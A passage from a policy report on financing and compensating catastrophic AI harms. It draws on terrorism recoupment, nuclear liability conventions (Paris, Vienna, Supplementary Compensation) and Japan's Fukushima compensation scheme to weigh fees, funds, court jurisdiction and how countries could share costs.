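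Under **recoupment**, the government pays after the event and recovers the money later. The United States has used this for terrorism since 2002, after the September 11 attacks led insurers to exclude terrorism from many commercial policies. Insurers must offer the cover but pay nothing in advance for federal support. After an attack that the government certifies, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80 percent of the remaining insured losses, and federal support stops when total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

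If an attack causes $30 billion of insured losses and the insurers' deductibles add up to $10 billion, the government pays 80 percent of the other $20 billion, or $16 billion, and the insurers pay the remaining $14 billion. The Treasury must then recover 140 percent of its payment, or $22.4 billion, through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. Recovery is mandatory only up to an industry-wide threshold, now in the tens of billions of dollars, and optional above it, so taxpayers are most likely to bear the cost of the largest attacks.

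Recoupment does not require estimating a probability in advance, which is an advantage when nobody can measure the risk. But a company that expects to share the bill equally with its competitors gains little by being careful. This would be a bigger problem for AI developers than it is for terrorism insurance, where policyholders do not create most of the risk. Collecting the money could also take a long time. If developers together earned $150 billion a year, a 5 percent surcharge would raise $7.5 billion a year, and recovering $100 billion would take more than 13 years, assuming the catastrophe did not ruin their business.

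Unless participation is mandatory, a fee charged in advance can also drive away the safest firms. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* warns that higher fees can have this effect on borrowers, leaving the government with the riskiest ones.

### Trout's insurer of last resort

Trout proposes a mandatory federal programme for developers that train models above a certain size. The government would indemnify them for losses that private insurers cannot cover and charge them a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on *effective compute*, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

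To set the price, a government agency would first estimate how much damage various disasters would cause. A yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would then estimate how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. In its simplest form, the fee would be the probability times the damage that the government covers. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 10,000 for a certain training run, and private sources covered the first $20 billion, the fee would be:

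$980 billion × 0.0001 = $98 million

Developers have an incentive to claim that the risk is low. To counter this, Trout proposes the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than respondents predicted score higher.

Suppose the question is whether a disaster has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. On average, respondents predict that 20 percent will say yes, but 30 percent do. A "yes" scores ln(30 ÷ 20) = 0.41, while a "no" scores ln(70 ÷ 80) = −0.13. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others predict, so each can expect to score best by answering honestly, provided most others do too.

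The payments would have to be large to outweigh a developer's interest in a lower fee. Alternatively, the agency could ignore a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's fee. Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts, fine developers for collusion and reward whistleblowers. Another advantage, in his view, is that developers could reveal what their private information implies about the risk without disclosing the information.

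If the survey ignores a developer's answers about its own fee, the developer could then exaggerate the danger to raise its competitors' fees. The survey also rewards honesty, but honest answers can be wrong. If nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the survey will produce an average of honest but poor guesses, much as Heyes thought nuclear premiums did. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

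A fee based only on compute would also repeat the fault Trout finds in the nuclear fee. Two developers that used the same amount of compute would pay the same fee, even if one had much better safeguards. Safety research might lower the experts' estimates, but only for all developers at once. The agency would need to adjust each developer's fee for precautions it could verify, which would require the inspections he hopes mostly to avoid.

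He would use the revenue partly to fund safety research, through a matching formula called *quadratic financing*. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula rewards research that several developers find useful, though they could abuse it by agreeing to fund each other's projects.

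Trout also wants to cover existential risks, but after such a catastrophe there might be no government left to pay and nobody to compensate. For those risks, the fee could help only as a tax that makes the catastrophe less likely by discouraging dangerous training.

For comparison, Trout discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in which courts would charge developers for uninsurable risks by awarding punitive damages in smaller, similar cases. Weil's proposal doesn't require a survey, but Trout objects that juries would have to guess how closely a small accident was related to a catastrophe, and that developers might hire better lawyers instead of improving safety.

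### The same calculation for AI

The following figures are only an illustration, since no accident record or engineering study supports them. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of damage, and the law caps liability at $20 billion. The probability is the chance that any developer causes such a catastrophe in a given year:

| Yearly probability for the industry | Implicit subsidy per year | Fee per training run, with 20 runs a year |
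|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $0.98 billion | $49 million |
| 1 percent | $9.8 billion | $490 million |

These amounts leave out any extra charge for uncertainty. If a private insurer charged three times the expected loss, the higher figure would rise to $29.4 billion a year. Experts could easily disagree about the probability by more than a factor of ten, so a legislature could not use the evidence to choose between the rows. It could still start at the lower figure, because charging nothing means assuming that the public's risk is zero.

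Abolishing the cap would remove only part of the subsidy. Suppose a catastrophe caused $1 trillion in losses, developers had jointly secured $20 billion, and the developer responsible could pay another $400 billion from its own assets. Victims or taxpayers would still bear $580 billion, an expected $580 million a year at an annual probability of 0.1%, or $5.8 billion at 1%.

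## Covering victims in other countries under the Paris and Vienna conventions

Victims or taxpayers bear any losses above a liability cap, and after a large accident some of them will live in countries that had no say over the cap. Suppose fallout from a reactor ruins the crop of a farmer 50 kilometres away, across a border. She could sue at home, but the operator may have no property there, and the courts in its own country may refuse to enforce the judgment. If she sues in the operator's country instead, she may have to prove negligence in an unfamiliar legal system, and the local law may reserve the operator's insurance for residents. Governments wrote the nuclear liability conventions so that people like her could collect compensation.

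### The rules the conventions share

The conventions make only the operator liable, whether or not it was at fault, and require it to hold insurance or other security. Tran notes that none of them excuses an operator from liability after a terrorist attack. The conventions also determine which country's courts hear claims, normally those of the country where the accident happened.

A single court matters because the money is limited. If courts in ten countries could each award damages from the same €700 million, the first successful plaintiffs might take all of it. One court can estimate the total claims before it divides the money. Other member countries must also recognise its final judgments, with few exceptions. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025), the British government's copy of the newest of these treaties,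 lets them refuse only for fraud, an unfair hearing, or conflict with public policy or basic standards of justice, and they may not re-examine the merits of the case. In exchange, the farmer has to pursue her claim in the operator's country.

The court must treat a foreign victim like a local one, but only up to the amount the treaty guarantees. National laws that provide more than this sometimes favour domestic victims. Finnish nuclear operators have unlimited liability to victims in Finland but owe at most €1.2 billion to victims elsewhere, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's country-by-country table, *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026). Swedish operators have unlimited liability to victims in the Nordic countries and in states without nuclear installations, but victims in other nuclear states get only as much as those states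 would give Swedish victims.

Each convention also sets a time limit for claims. Under the Paris Convention, victims used to have 10 years to claim for injury or death, which was too short for many cancers. They now have 30 years. Claims for property damage generally still expire after 10 years.

### Paris and Brussels

A group of mostly western European countries signed the Paris Convention in 1960, and it came into force in 1968. It has 16 members, 13 of which also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963, which adds public money to what the operator pays.

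The original amounts were tiny. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021) puts the old minimum for an operator at about €6 million and the Paris-Brussels total at about €372 million. Members agreed on much larger sums in 2004, and these took effect on 1 January 2022. For an accident at a power reactor, the money now comes in three layers:

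- The operator provides at least €700 million, usually through insurance.
- The country where the reactor stands adds enough public money to bring the total to €1.2 billion, which is €500 million if the operator provides only the minimum.
- All the Brussels members together contribute up to another €300 million.

The resulting €1.5 billion is less than 1 percent of the $200 billion or more that Fukushima cost. It would cover about 2 percent of the damage to the public alone, which the Congressional Research Service put above $90 billion based on media reports. American reactor owners would have to provide roughly ten times as much.

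Members can provide more than the required minimum. The Netherlands has promised public money up to a total of €3.2 billion. France, which has by far the most reactors in the group, keeps its operators' liability at the €700 million minimum. Britain started at the same minimum in 2022 and adds €100 million a year until it reaches €1.2 billion.

The 2004 changes took almost 18 years to come into force, partly because the European Union wanted its members to ratify together. The other obstacle was getting insurers to cover the new liabilities. The changes made operators pay for environmental restoration, precautions and several kinds of economic loss, because Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had shown that these could make up much of the damage. Insurers eventually agreed to cover all of them. In most member countries, however, they still won't cover injury claims made more than ten years after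 an accident, so operators need another form of security for those claims. If an operator has less security than required, or none, its government must make up the difference.

### Vienna and the Joint Protocol

The Vienna Convention of 1963 applies much the same rules to countries anywhere in the world. It came into force in 1977 and had 48 members in January 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Burkina Faso steps into nuclear era* (2026). Many of them have no reactors.

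Its minimum liability is $5 million, measured by the value of the dollar in gold in 1963, when an ounce cost $35. This makes the minimum surprisingly hard to state today:

$5 million ÷ $35 = 142,857 ounces

At $4,000 an ounce, that much gold would be worth about $571 million. Members apply the clause differently. Philippine law sets liability at a flat $5 million, while Brazil uses the gold-based figure and requires $235 million of security. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's table lists several members without reactors as having unlimited liability only because they have passed no law to limit it. These members don't specify any security either, so a victim there might be able to claim any amount but have nobody able to pay it.

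A 1997 protocol raised the Vienna Convention's minimum liability to 300 million Special Drawing Rights, a unit the International Monetary Fund calculates from several major currencies. This was about €372 million at the end of 2021. A government can halve the operator's share if it pays the other half. Only 16 countries are listed as bound by the protocol, so the old minimum still applies to most Vienna members. Neither the original convention nor the amended one creates a shared international fund.

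Until the late 1980s, the Paris and Vienna conventions operated separately. If a Hungarian reactor had contaminated a German farm, the farmer could not have claimed compensation from Hungary's operator under the Vienna Convention, because Germany belonged to the Paris Convention. Governments negotiated the Joint Protocol of 1988 after Chernobyl to link the two. Among countries that have joined the protocol, only one convention applies to each accident, and victims in countries that belong to the other convention can claim under the one that applies.

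The protocol gives these victims access to the operator's money but not to every public fund. The German farmer could claim under Hungarian law, which makes SDR 300 million available. The operator provides SDR 100 million of this and the state provides the rest. A Hungarian farmer harmed by a German reactor could claim against the reactor's operator but could not receive money from the Brussels layers, which are only for victims in Brussels countries.

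### The Convention on Supplementary Compensation

The United States never joined the Paris or Vienna conventions, which let victims sue only the operator. American law lets them sue suppliers too, although the operator's cover pays the damages. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, adopted in 1997, lets a country keep this arrangement if its law already contained it at the start of 1995 and ensures at least SDR 1 billion for an accident at a power plant. The convention required five members with a combined 400,000 megawatts of reactor thermal capacity, and it did not come into force until April 2015.

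The Convention on Supplementary Compensation now has 12 members: Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom joined in January 2026 and is the only country that can draw on both the Brussels fund and this convention's fund. According to BILL's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026), the European Commission proposed in July that Lithuania and Poland take part.

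The country where the accident happens must make SDR 300 million available. If claims exceed that amount, all members contribute to a second layer, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency put at SDR 117.9 million in early 2026. Like American reactor owners, the members have promised to pay after an accident and hold no cash for this layer in advance.

Each member's contribution has two parts. It pays SDR 300 per megawatt of its reactors' heat output. The members then raise a further 10 percent of that total and divide it according to their *UN rates*, the percentages of the United Nations budget that they pay:

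*contribution = 300 × own capacity + 0.1 × 300 × total capacity × (own UN rate ÷ sum of members' UN rates)*

A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat therefore adds SDR 900,000 to the first part. That is roughly a hundredth of the retrospective premium that an American owner could owe for the same reactor after a domestic accident.

There is also a limit on what each country pays for accidents elsewhere. At the present scale of membership, this is its UN rate plus 8 percentage points, applied to the total contributions before any limit. Suppose State A has 300,000 megawatts and a UN rate of 22 percent, State B has 100,000 megawatts and a rate of 7 percent, and State C has no reactors and a rate of 1 percent. In millions of SDR, they would pay:

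| | State A | State B | State C | Total fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limits | 98.8 | 32.8 | 0.4 | 132.0 |
| After an accident in A | 98.8 | 19.8 | 0.4 | 119.0 |
| After an accident in B | 39.6 | 32.8 | 0.4 | 72.8 |

The limit protects a country with many reactors from paying most of the compensation for accidents in other countries, but it leaves less money for victims of an accident in a smaller country.

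Half of the fund is open to victims in every member country, and the other half is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. This reservation does not apply if that country has already promised SDR 600 million or more on equal terms. People in non-member countries cannot draw on the fund.

In January 2026 the members agreed to exempt every country without reactors from contributing. Only those on the lowest UN rate are exempt now. The change would cost the fund SDR 3,756, or about £4,000, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026). The British government hopes it will encourage more countries to join. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026), however,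 the exemption takes effect only after every member has ratified it, so amending the treaty is slow even when the members agree and almost no money is at stake.

The United States has argued longer about its own share. In 2007 Congress decided that American nuclear suppliers would reimburse the government for contributions after accidents abroad that Price-Anderson does not cover. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Section 934 Report* (2018), Congress reasoned that the convention gives suppliers predictable liability instead of potentially open-ended liability. Other members don't charge their suppliers this way, according to Morgan Lewis (2015).

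The Department of Energy had to write a formula that divided the cost according to risk. It asked for comments in 2010, proposed a rule in December 2014 and held a workshop in 2016. The Congressional Research Service still described the formula as under development in February 2025, more than 17 years after the law passed.

The department cannot satisfy every supplier because together they must cover the whole contribution. World Nuclear News' *Obstacles to CSC for Nuclear Damage* called this a "zero-sum game", since any reduction for one group of suppliers raises the bill for another. It is also hard to say whether a company that designed a reactor decades ago creates more risk than one that sells it new valves every year. The amount in dispute is small, as the entire international fund is worth about as much as the maximum retrospective premium for one American reactor. No accident has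 required money from the fund, so nobody has had to settle the question.

The main instruments now compare as follows:

| Instrument | In force | Members | Money for one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, as revised | 1968, revised 2022 | 16 | at least €700 million | operator |
| Brussels, as revised | 1974, revised 2022 | 13 | €1.5 billion, including Paris | operator, home state, all members |
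| Vienna | 1977 | 48 | at least $5 million in 1963 gold dollars | operator |
| Vienna protocol of 1997 | 2003 | 16 | at least SDR 300 million | operator, with state help allowed |
| Joint Protocol | 1992 | 31 in 2021 | none of its own | links Paris and Vienna |
| Supplementary Compensation | 2015 | 12 | SDR 300 million plus about SDR 118 million | operator or home state, then all members |

### Chernobyl and the countries outside

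In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread fallout across much of Europe. Authorities in several countries restricted the sale of milk, vegetables or meat, and Britain kept some controls on sheep until 2012. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, so foreign farmers had no treaty claim against it. Some got help from their own governments. Those governments could have argued that the Soviet Union had breached a general duty not to harm its neighbours, but none brought a formal claim.

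Even if the Soviet Union had joined the Vienna Convention, foreign farmers would have had to sue in a Soviet court, and the convention's minimum liability was far too small for damage across a continent. But they would have had a defendant who was liable without proof of fault.

Russia has since joined the Vienna Convention, but not the Joint Protocol. If an accident at the Leningrad plant, on the Gulf of Finland, contaminated farms in Finland, Finnish victims would still have no treaty claim because Finland belongs to the Paris Convention. Russian law makes operators' liability unlimited but does not require a specific amount of financial security.

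China, South Korea, Pakistan and South Africa belong to none of these conventions. According to a table entry last updated in 2011, China's law provides 300 million yuan from the operator and 800 million yuan or more from the state, roughly $150 million together. If an accident in China harmed people in Japan, the Supplementary Compensation fund would pay them nothing, even though Japan is a member, because it covers only accidents for which a member's operator is liable. The United States belongs only to the Supplementary Compensation convention, so it shares no nuclear liability treaty with France or Germany.

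Some countries stay out for reasons that an AI treaty would also have to address. Austria and Luxembourg signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it. Neither has a working nuclear power plant, though both have neighbours that do or did. By joining, such a country agrees that its citizens will claim in foreign courts and accept foreign limits on liability. Tran recounts that Austria and Germany also objected during the drafting that making only the operator liable would spare other people whose negligence had caused the accident. The revised Paris Convention now covers victims in any country without nuclear installations, even if that country has not joined. This protects the victims but gives their country one less reason to join.

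### Which court would hear AI claims

A reactor stays where it was built, so the place of a nuclear accident is usually obvious, but an AI accident could be much harder to locate. Suppose a Californian developer trains a model in Texas and runs it on servers in Ireland, and a customer in Singapore uses it as an agent that shuts down power companies in 30 countries. Even a small case can raise the question of which court and which law should apply. Tran shows how unsettled that question remains with the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal.

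If courts where the harm happened heard the claims, victims could sue at home, in their own language, under a law their own legislature wrote. This works for the mayor, but after the blackout 30 courts would divide the same money. Victims whose courts finished first could take most of it, leaving the rest to victims in countries with slow courts. Some judgments would also be worthless unless the United States agreed to enforce them.

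Sending claims to the courts of the country where the servers were looks most like the nuclear rule. But a developer can move a model between data centres within hours, or run parts of the same task in several countries. Irish judges could have to handle claims from 30 countries because the developer had used server capacity in Ireland, and a developer could choose its future court by choosing where to rent computers. Using the place of training has the same weakness, and that place may have even less to do with the accident, which could happen a year later.

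Of the available places to hear claims from an AI catastrophe, the developer's home country is probably the best. The developer's records, managers and most of its assets are likely to be there, and one court could oversee the whole fund. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation has a comparable fallback for nuclear accidents. When nobody can determine with certainty where an accident happened, the courts of the country responsible for the installation hear the claims.

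The greatest weakness of relying on the developer's home courts is that the home country may want to protect a company it regards as a strategic asset. Foreign victims could reasonably suspect that its courts or legislature would favour the developer. The convention itself should therefore set the minimum compensation and the rules of proof, and let governments bring claims on behalf of their residents. It could also require a claims office in every member country, so that a victim in Kenya, for example, would not need an American lawyer. Tran points to the vaccine injury schemes that international bodies set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, which paid people without proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts. A similar procedure could handle small AI claims while the home court dealt with the total compensation.

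A developer might also move its headquarters on paper to a lenient country. To prevent this, the convention could define a developer's home as the country where the people who control its most capable models work. The developer would register there before releasing a model, and that country would have to ensure that the developer held the required financial security. For downloadable models, that country would remain responsible after publication, since copies could end up anywhere.

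### How countries could divide the cost

Nuclear conventions mostly charge countries for reactors, which are easy to count. An AI convention could count computing power, developers' revenue or the use of AI in each country. Suppose three members must raise $1 billion. State A is home to most of the developers. State B has no developers but hosts many of their data centres, and State C has many users and one small developer. With made-up shares, they might pay, in millions of dollars:

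| Basis for the contribution | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power located in the country | 600 | 350 | 50 |
| Computing power controlled by its developers | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Revenue of its developers | 950 | 0 | 50 |
| Use of AI in the country | 300 | 100 | 600 |

Counting the data centres in each country would be simplest, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. But State B would pay for models it does not control, and might turn data centres away or refuse to join. Counting the computing power that a country's developers control would tie the charge more closely to the decisions that create the risk, but members would have to share information that rival governments may consider secret. Under the Supplementary Compensation treaty, each country submits a list of its reactors, and others have three months to object. A list of large data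 centres and their main users could work the same way, but a government could hide who was using a data centre more easily than it could hide a reactor.

Computing power is also a less stable measure than a reactor's thermal power, because better algorithms can make the same amount of computing produce a more dangerous model. An AI convention would need an independent body to revise the measure each year without requiring every member to ratify the change.

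Revenue is a better guide to what a country's developers can afford, and auditors already check it. But a company that gives away a powerful model may earn nothing from it, and multinational companies have long recorded income in whichever country suits them. Charging by use has some appeal because users share the benefits of AI, but most of the cost would then fall on State C, which has little power over how developers build their models. Its taxpayers would largely be funding their own compensation.

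The best basis for contributions to the main fund is therefore probably the computing power that each country's developers control, with no charge for countries that have no frontier developer. The fund would lose little money by exempting these countries if computing power is as concentrated as in the example, and they would have one less reason to stay out. The exemption would also address Tran's concern that high national funding requirements could exclude poorer countries, because only countries with frontier developers would have to meet them.

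The nuclear limit on contributions would shrink the fund much more here. State A, with a UN rate of 22 percent, would pay at most 30 percent of the total after an accident caused by State C's developer. Its contribution would fall from $900 million to $300 million, and the fund from $1 billion to $400 million. A country with most of the industry might refuse to join without some limit, but that limit would have to be much higher than the nuclear one.

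### What developers outside the convention would owe

Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make any agreement on AI liability hard to negotiate, and does not propose a specific design. The Supplementary Compensation treaty could not take effect until its members had a minimum amount of reactor capacity. If an AI convention set a similar but high minimum for computing power, either country might be able to block it by staying out. A smaller group could begin without them, but its fund would cover few of the most capable models.

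A developer based in a non-member country would owe nothing under the convention, but it could still owe damages under the ordinary law of each country where it caused harm. Without the convention's protections, it might face lawsuits in all 30 countries at once, with no common limit on the total. That gives an international company some reason to want its government to join. The British government similarly argues that wider membership in the nuclear treaties reduces the chance of claims outside them.

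Victims could collect only from assets within reach of a court willing to enforce their award. If courts in member countries awarded $5 billion against a foreign developer that had $800 million there in property and money owed by customers, victims could recover at most $800 million. To make more money available, member countries could require every developer that sells to their residents, wherever it is based, to hold the same financial security as developers based in member countries. They could enforce this by barring local companies from buying access to uninsured models. A developer that sold nothing in member countries, or published its model for anyone to download, could ignore the requirement.

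People in member countries would still need help after an accident involving an AI model from a non-member country. The nuclear fund refuses claims when the operator is in a non-member country, which gives countries with reactors more reason to join but leaves victims with nothing. An AI convention could pay residents of member countries from a smaller, separate layer of funding and then try to recover the money from the developer. It would make sense for members to contribute to this layer according to their use of AI, since it would protect their own residents and no member would control the developer.

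## Paying claims after Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 is the only one in which a country with a nuclear compensation law has had to pay for catastrophic damage. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had paid ¥11.74 trillion (about $78 billion at ¥150 to the dollar) by 31 July 2026, according to its progress report *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026). Older estimates in dollars are higher partly because the yen has lost almost half its value against the dollar since 2011.

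### The first ¥120 billion

Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961) makes operators liable without limit and bars claims against anyone else. A revision described in World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws* doubled the financial security the Act requires for each power plant to ¥120 billion, about $800 million, 14 months before the accident.

Operators normally provide this security by buying liability insurance from private insurers and paying the state a fee for an indemnity against losses that the insurance does not cover. *TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi accident* (Burns and Vásquez-Maignan, 2012) shows both contracts within the same ¥120 billion, so their amounts are not added together. Japan's nuclear insurers exclude earthquakes and tsunamis, which can damage a power station and the surrounding towns on the same day, so only the state's indemnity paid out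 after March 2011.

TEPCO has received ¥188.9 billion under the indemnity, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). The amount above ¥120 billion probably relates to Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant nearby, because the Act requires security for each site and the official compensation guidelines cover both plants.

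TEPCO might have owed nothing, because the Act excuses the operator if "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" causes the damage, and the earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0. The government decided that the exemption did not apply, and TEPCO paid. If it had applied, victims would have had no claim against anyone, and the state would have been required only to take "the necessary measures" to help them. An AI statute that excused developers after exceptional cyberattacks would leave victims equally exposed and give every developer a reason to call its own accident exceptional.

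The damage has been about a hundred times the required security. The official cost estimate in the table comes from *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), a business plan that TEPCO wrote with NDF, the public body that finances TEPCO's payments.

| Measure of the damage | Amount | Multiple of ¥120 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by 31 July 2026 | ¥11.74 trillion | 98 |
| TEPCO's estimate of the total, March 2026 | ¥13.76 trillion | 115 |
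| Government's estimate of the total | ¥15.4 trillion | 128 |

The first multiple is 62 when measured against the ¥188.9 billion that the state paid. None of these amounts includes the roughly ¥5.4 trillion that TEPCO has spent or expects to spend on dismantling the wrecked reactors.

TEPCO's first estimate of its compensation bill, in October 2011, was ¥1.01 trillion, and it has raised the figure 24 times since. Even without the ¥5.3 trillion now expected for decontamination and related work, the latest estimate is more than eight times the first. A fund that fixed its payments based on a first-year estimate would have run out of money or paid victims a fraction of their losses.

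### A pool built after the accident

The 1961 Act requires the government to help an operator whose damages exceed its security, if the government thinks this necessary and the Diet, Japan's parliament, approves. But it does not specify an amount or a source of money. The Diet settled both after the accident. In August 2011 it created the body now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF), which works like this:

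1. The government gives NDF special bonds, up to a limit of ¥15.4 trillion. They pay no interest, and NDF can exchange them for cash when it needs money.
2. TEPCO and NDF estimate the cost of claims in a business plan, which ministers must approve.
3. When TEPCO is about to run out of money for claims, it asks NDF for a grant. It received ¥4.8 billion on 24 August 2026, after its 172nd request, so it has asked about once a month.
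4. TEPCO pays the victims.
5. Every nuclear operator pays NDF a *general contribution* each year, and TEPCO pays a *special contribution* as well. NDF keeps what it needs for its own work and passes the rest to the Treasury.

By that August, TEPCO had received ¥11.75 trillion from the grants and the indemnity together, slightly more than it had paid victims by the end of July. The state has in effect advanced all the compensation. Victims did not have to wait for the utilities' contributions, whereas American victims might have to wait for retrospective premiums because these are capped each year.

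The grants are not loans, so TEPCO does not have to record them as debt. NDF and TEPCO expected the company to have net assets of only ¥1.5 trillion in March 2026, so a debt of more than ¥11 trillion would have made it insolvent.

The plan for recovering the money treats three kinds of cost differently:

| Cost | Amount | Intended source |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for victims | ¥9.2 trillion | yearly contributions from TEPCO and other nuclear operators |
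| Decontamination and waste | ¥4 trillion | profit from selling NDF's shares in TEPCO |
| Interim storage of contaminated soil | ¥2.2 trillion | the national energy budget |

NDF and TEPCO assume that TEPCO will pay about ¥100 billion a year in special contributions and ¥67.6 billion in general contributions. At that rate, TEPCO alone would need 55 years to cover the ¥9.2 trillion in compensation. They expect to reach that total around 2040 because the other operators also contribute. For most of the 2010s, general contributions totaled about ¥163 billion a year, of which TEPCO paid roughly a third.

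Much of this money comes from electricity customers, because utilities can include general contributions in their prices. Since 2020, the government has also allowed utilities to recover ¥2.4 trillion over 40 years through grid charges. It reasoned that customers in earlier decades should have paid into a fund for nuclear accidents but did not. Households pay the charge even if they buy electricity from companies with no reactors.

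The decontamination money is the least certain. To make ¥4 trillion on its shares, NDF would need TEPCO's market value to reach ¥7.5 trillion. NDF and TEPCO work out the necessary yearly profit by assuming that investors value the company at 17 times its profit:

¥7.5 trillion ÷ 17 ≈ ¥440 billion

They round this to ¥450 billion. But the highest figure they forecast in the plan is ¥300 billion, for the year to March 2035, which would imply a market value of about ¥5.1 trillion. They acknowledge that they do not yet know how to raise the ¥4 trillion. If the shares never earn that much, taxpayers will probably cover the difference.

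Taxpayers also bear the interest. NDF pays nothing for the bonds, but the government has to borrow when NDF exchanges them for cash. At an interest rate of 1 percent, the interest on ¥10 trillion of outstanding support would be ¥100 billion a year, as much as the whole special contribution that TEPCO expects to pay.

**Why the state kept TEPCO solvent.** According to Japanese Law Translation, a government website, NDF's purpose under the 2011 law is to ensure prompt compensation and a stable electricity supply. TEPCO supplied the Tokyo region and was the only company with the staff and knowledge to manage the damaged reactors. Bankruptcy would also have hurt victims, because Japanese law gave TEPCO's bondholders first claim on its assets, while the 1961 Act gives victims priority only over the insurance and indemnity money.

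Keeping TEPCO out of bankruptcy also protected its lenders, who might otherwise have lost a great deal. They had lent money to a company with too little insurance, but they largely avoided the loss, and customers and taxpayers took on more of it. Shareholders did worse than lenders. TEPCO has paid no dividend since the accident, and NDF holds more than half of the votes and can raise its share above two thirds.

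American reactor owners know before an accident how much they could owe. Japan's other utilities learned in August 2011 that they would have to help pay for another company's accident, with no fixed limit on the total. They had little choice, since they were regulated regional monopolies that could not move abroad and could pass the cost on to customers. Frontier developers could challenge such a charge in court, move some of their business, or lose customers if they raised prices. A government that waited until after an AI catastrophe to build a pool would therefore find it much harder to collect the money than Japan did.

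### How victims claimed

The 1961 Act allows the government to set up a committee that writes compensation guidelines and mediates disputes. The committee issued its first guidelines in April 2011 and a much fuller set in August. The guidelines list the losses TEPCO must cover and give standard amounts for some of them, such as ¥100,000 a month (about $670) to each evacuee for distress. They do not bind the courts. NDF and TEPCO promise not to treat the amounts as an upper limit. A victim can claim directly from TEPCO, go to a state mediation centre, or sue.

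TEPCO began provisional payments in April 2011, at ¥1 million for an evacuated household and ¥750,000 for a person living alone. It could make these payments without working out the final loss. They total ¥156 billion, or 1.3 percent of what TEPCO has paid so far. The Diet also passed an emergency law in 2011 that let the state make provisional payments itself.

The main payments did not start until October 2011, seven months after the accident, according to TEPCO's *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026), a report to the guidelines committee. The first claim form for individuals ran to about 60 pages, with a guide of more than 150. By late October 2012, TEPCO had paid ¥1.33 trillion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012). That is about 11 percent of the total paid to date.

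Owners could not claim for houses and residential land until March 2013, or for farmland until that November. In April 2014 TEPCO added payments towards a new home, because an old house in the countryside was often worth too little to cover the price of one elsewhere. Many families therefore had to decide where to live before they knew what they would get for the home they had left.

By the end of July 2026, TEPCO had received almost 4 million claims and made 3.65 million payments. Some of the remaining claims may still be under review, so the difference does not show how many it refused. The average payment varied widely by type of claimant:

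| Type of claim | Payments | Total | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuees and other individuals | 1.14 million | ¥3.56 trillion | ¥3.1 million |
| "Voluntary" evacuation | 2.00 million | ¥449 billion | ¥224,000 |
| Businesses, without decontamination | 0.50 million | ¥3.80 trillion | ¥7.5 million |

The first two rows run to the end of May 2026 and the third to the end of July. Many people received several payments, so the average per person is higher.

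Apart from decontamination, the largest item is the ¥2.16 trillion TEPCO has agreed to pay for restrictions on selling products and for what Japanese law calls harm from rumours, when customers avoid safe products from an affected area. Damaged or lost property accounts for ¥1.51 trillion and distress for ¥1.34 trillion. An AI fund would face similar claims if customers stopped using safe products after an accident, and the statute would need to specify how long afterwards it covers such losses.

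Compensation depended heavily on where a person had lived. The government first evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant and told people between 20 and 30 kilometres to stay indoors. On 22 April 2011 it replaced the outer ring with areas where people had to leave and areas where they had to be ready to leave. From the end of June, it also identified spots where a person might receive a radiation dose of more than 20 millisieverts in a year, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

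People outside the compulsory zones who left out of fear were called "voluntary" evacuees. The committee at first set the same standard payments for them as for people who stayed in the same areas, ¥80,000 for most adults and ¥400,000 for children and pregnant women. An adult evacuated from a compulsory zone received ¥1.2 million for a year's distress, 15 times as much as most adults outside it. The boundary made millions of payments quick to calculate, but neighbours on either side of it could have similar fears and exposure, which made the gap hard to justify.

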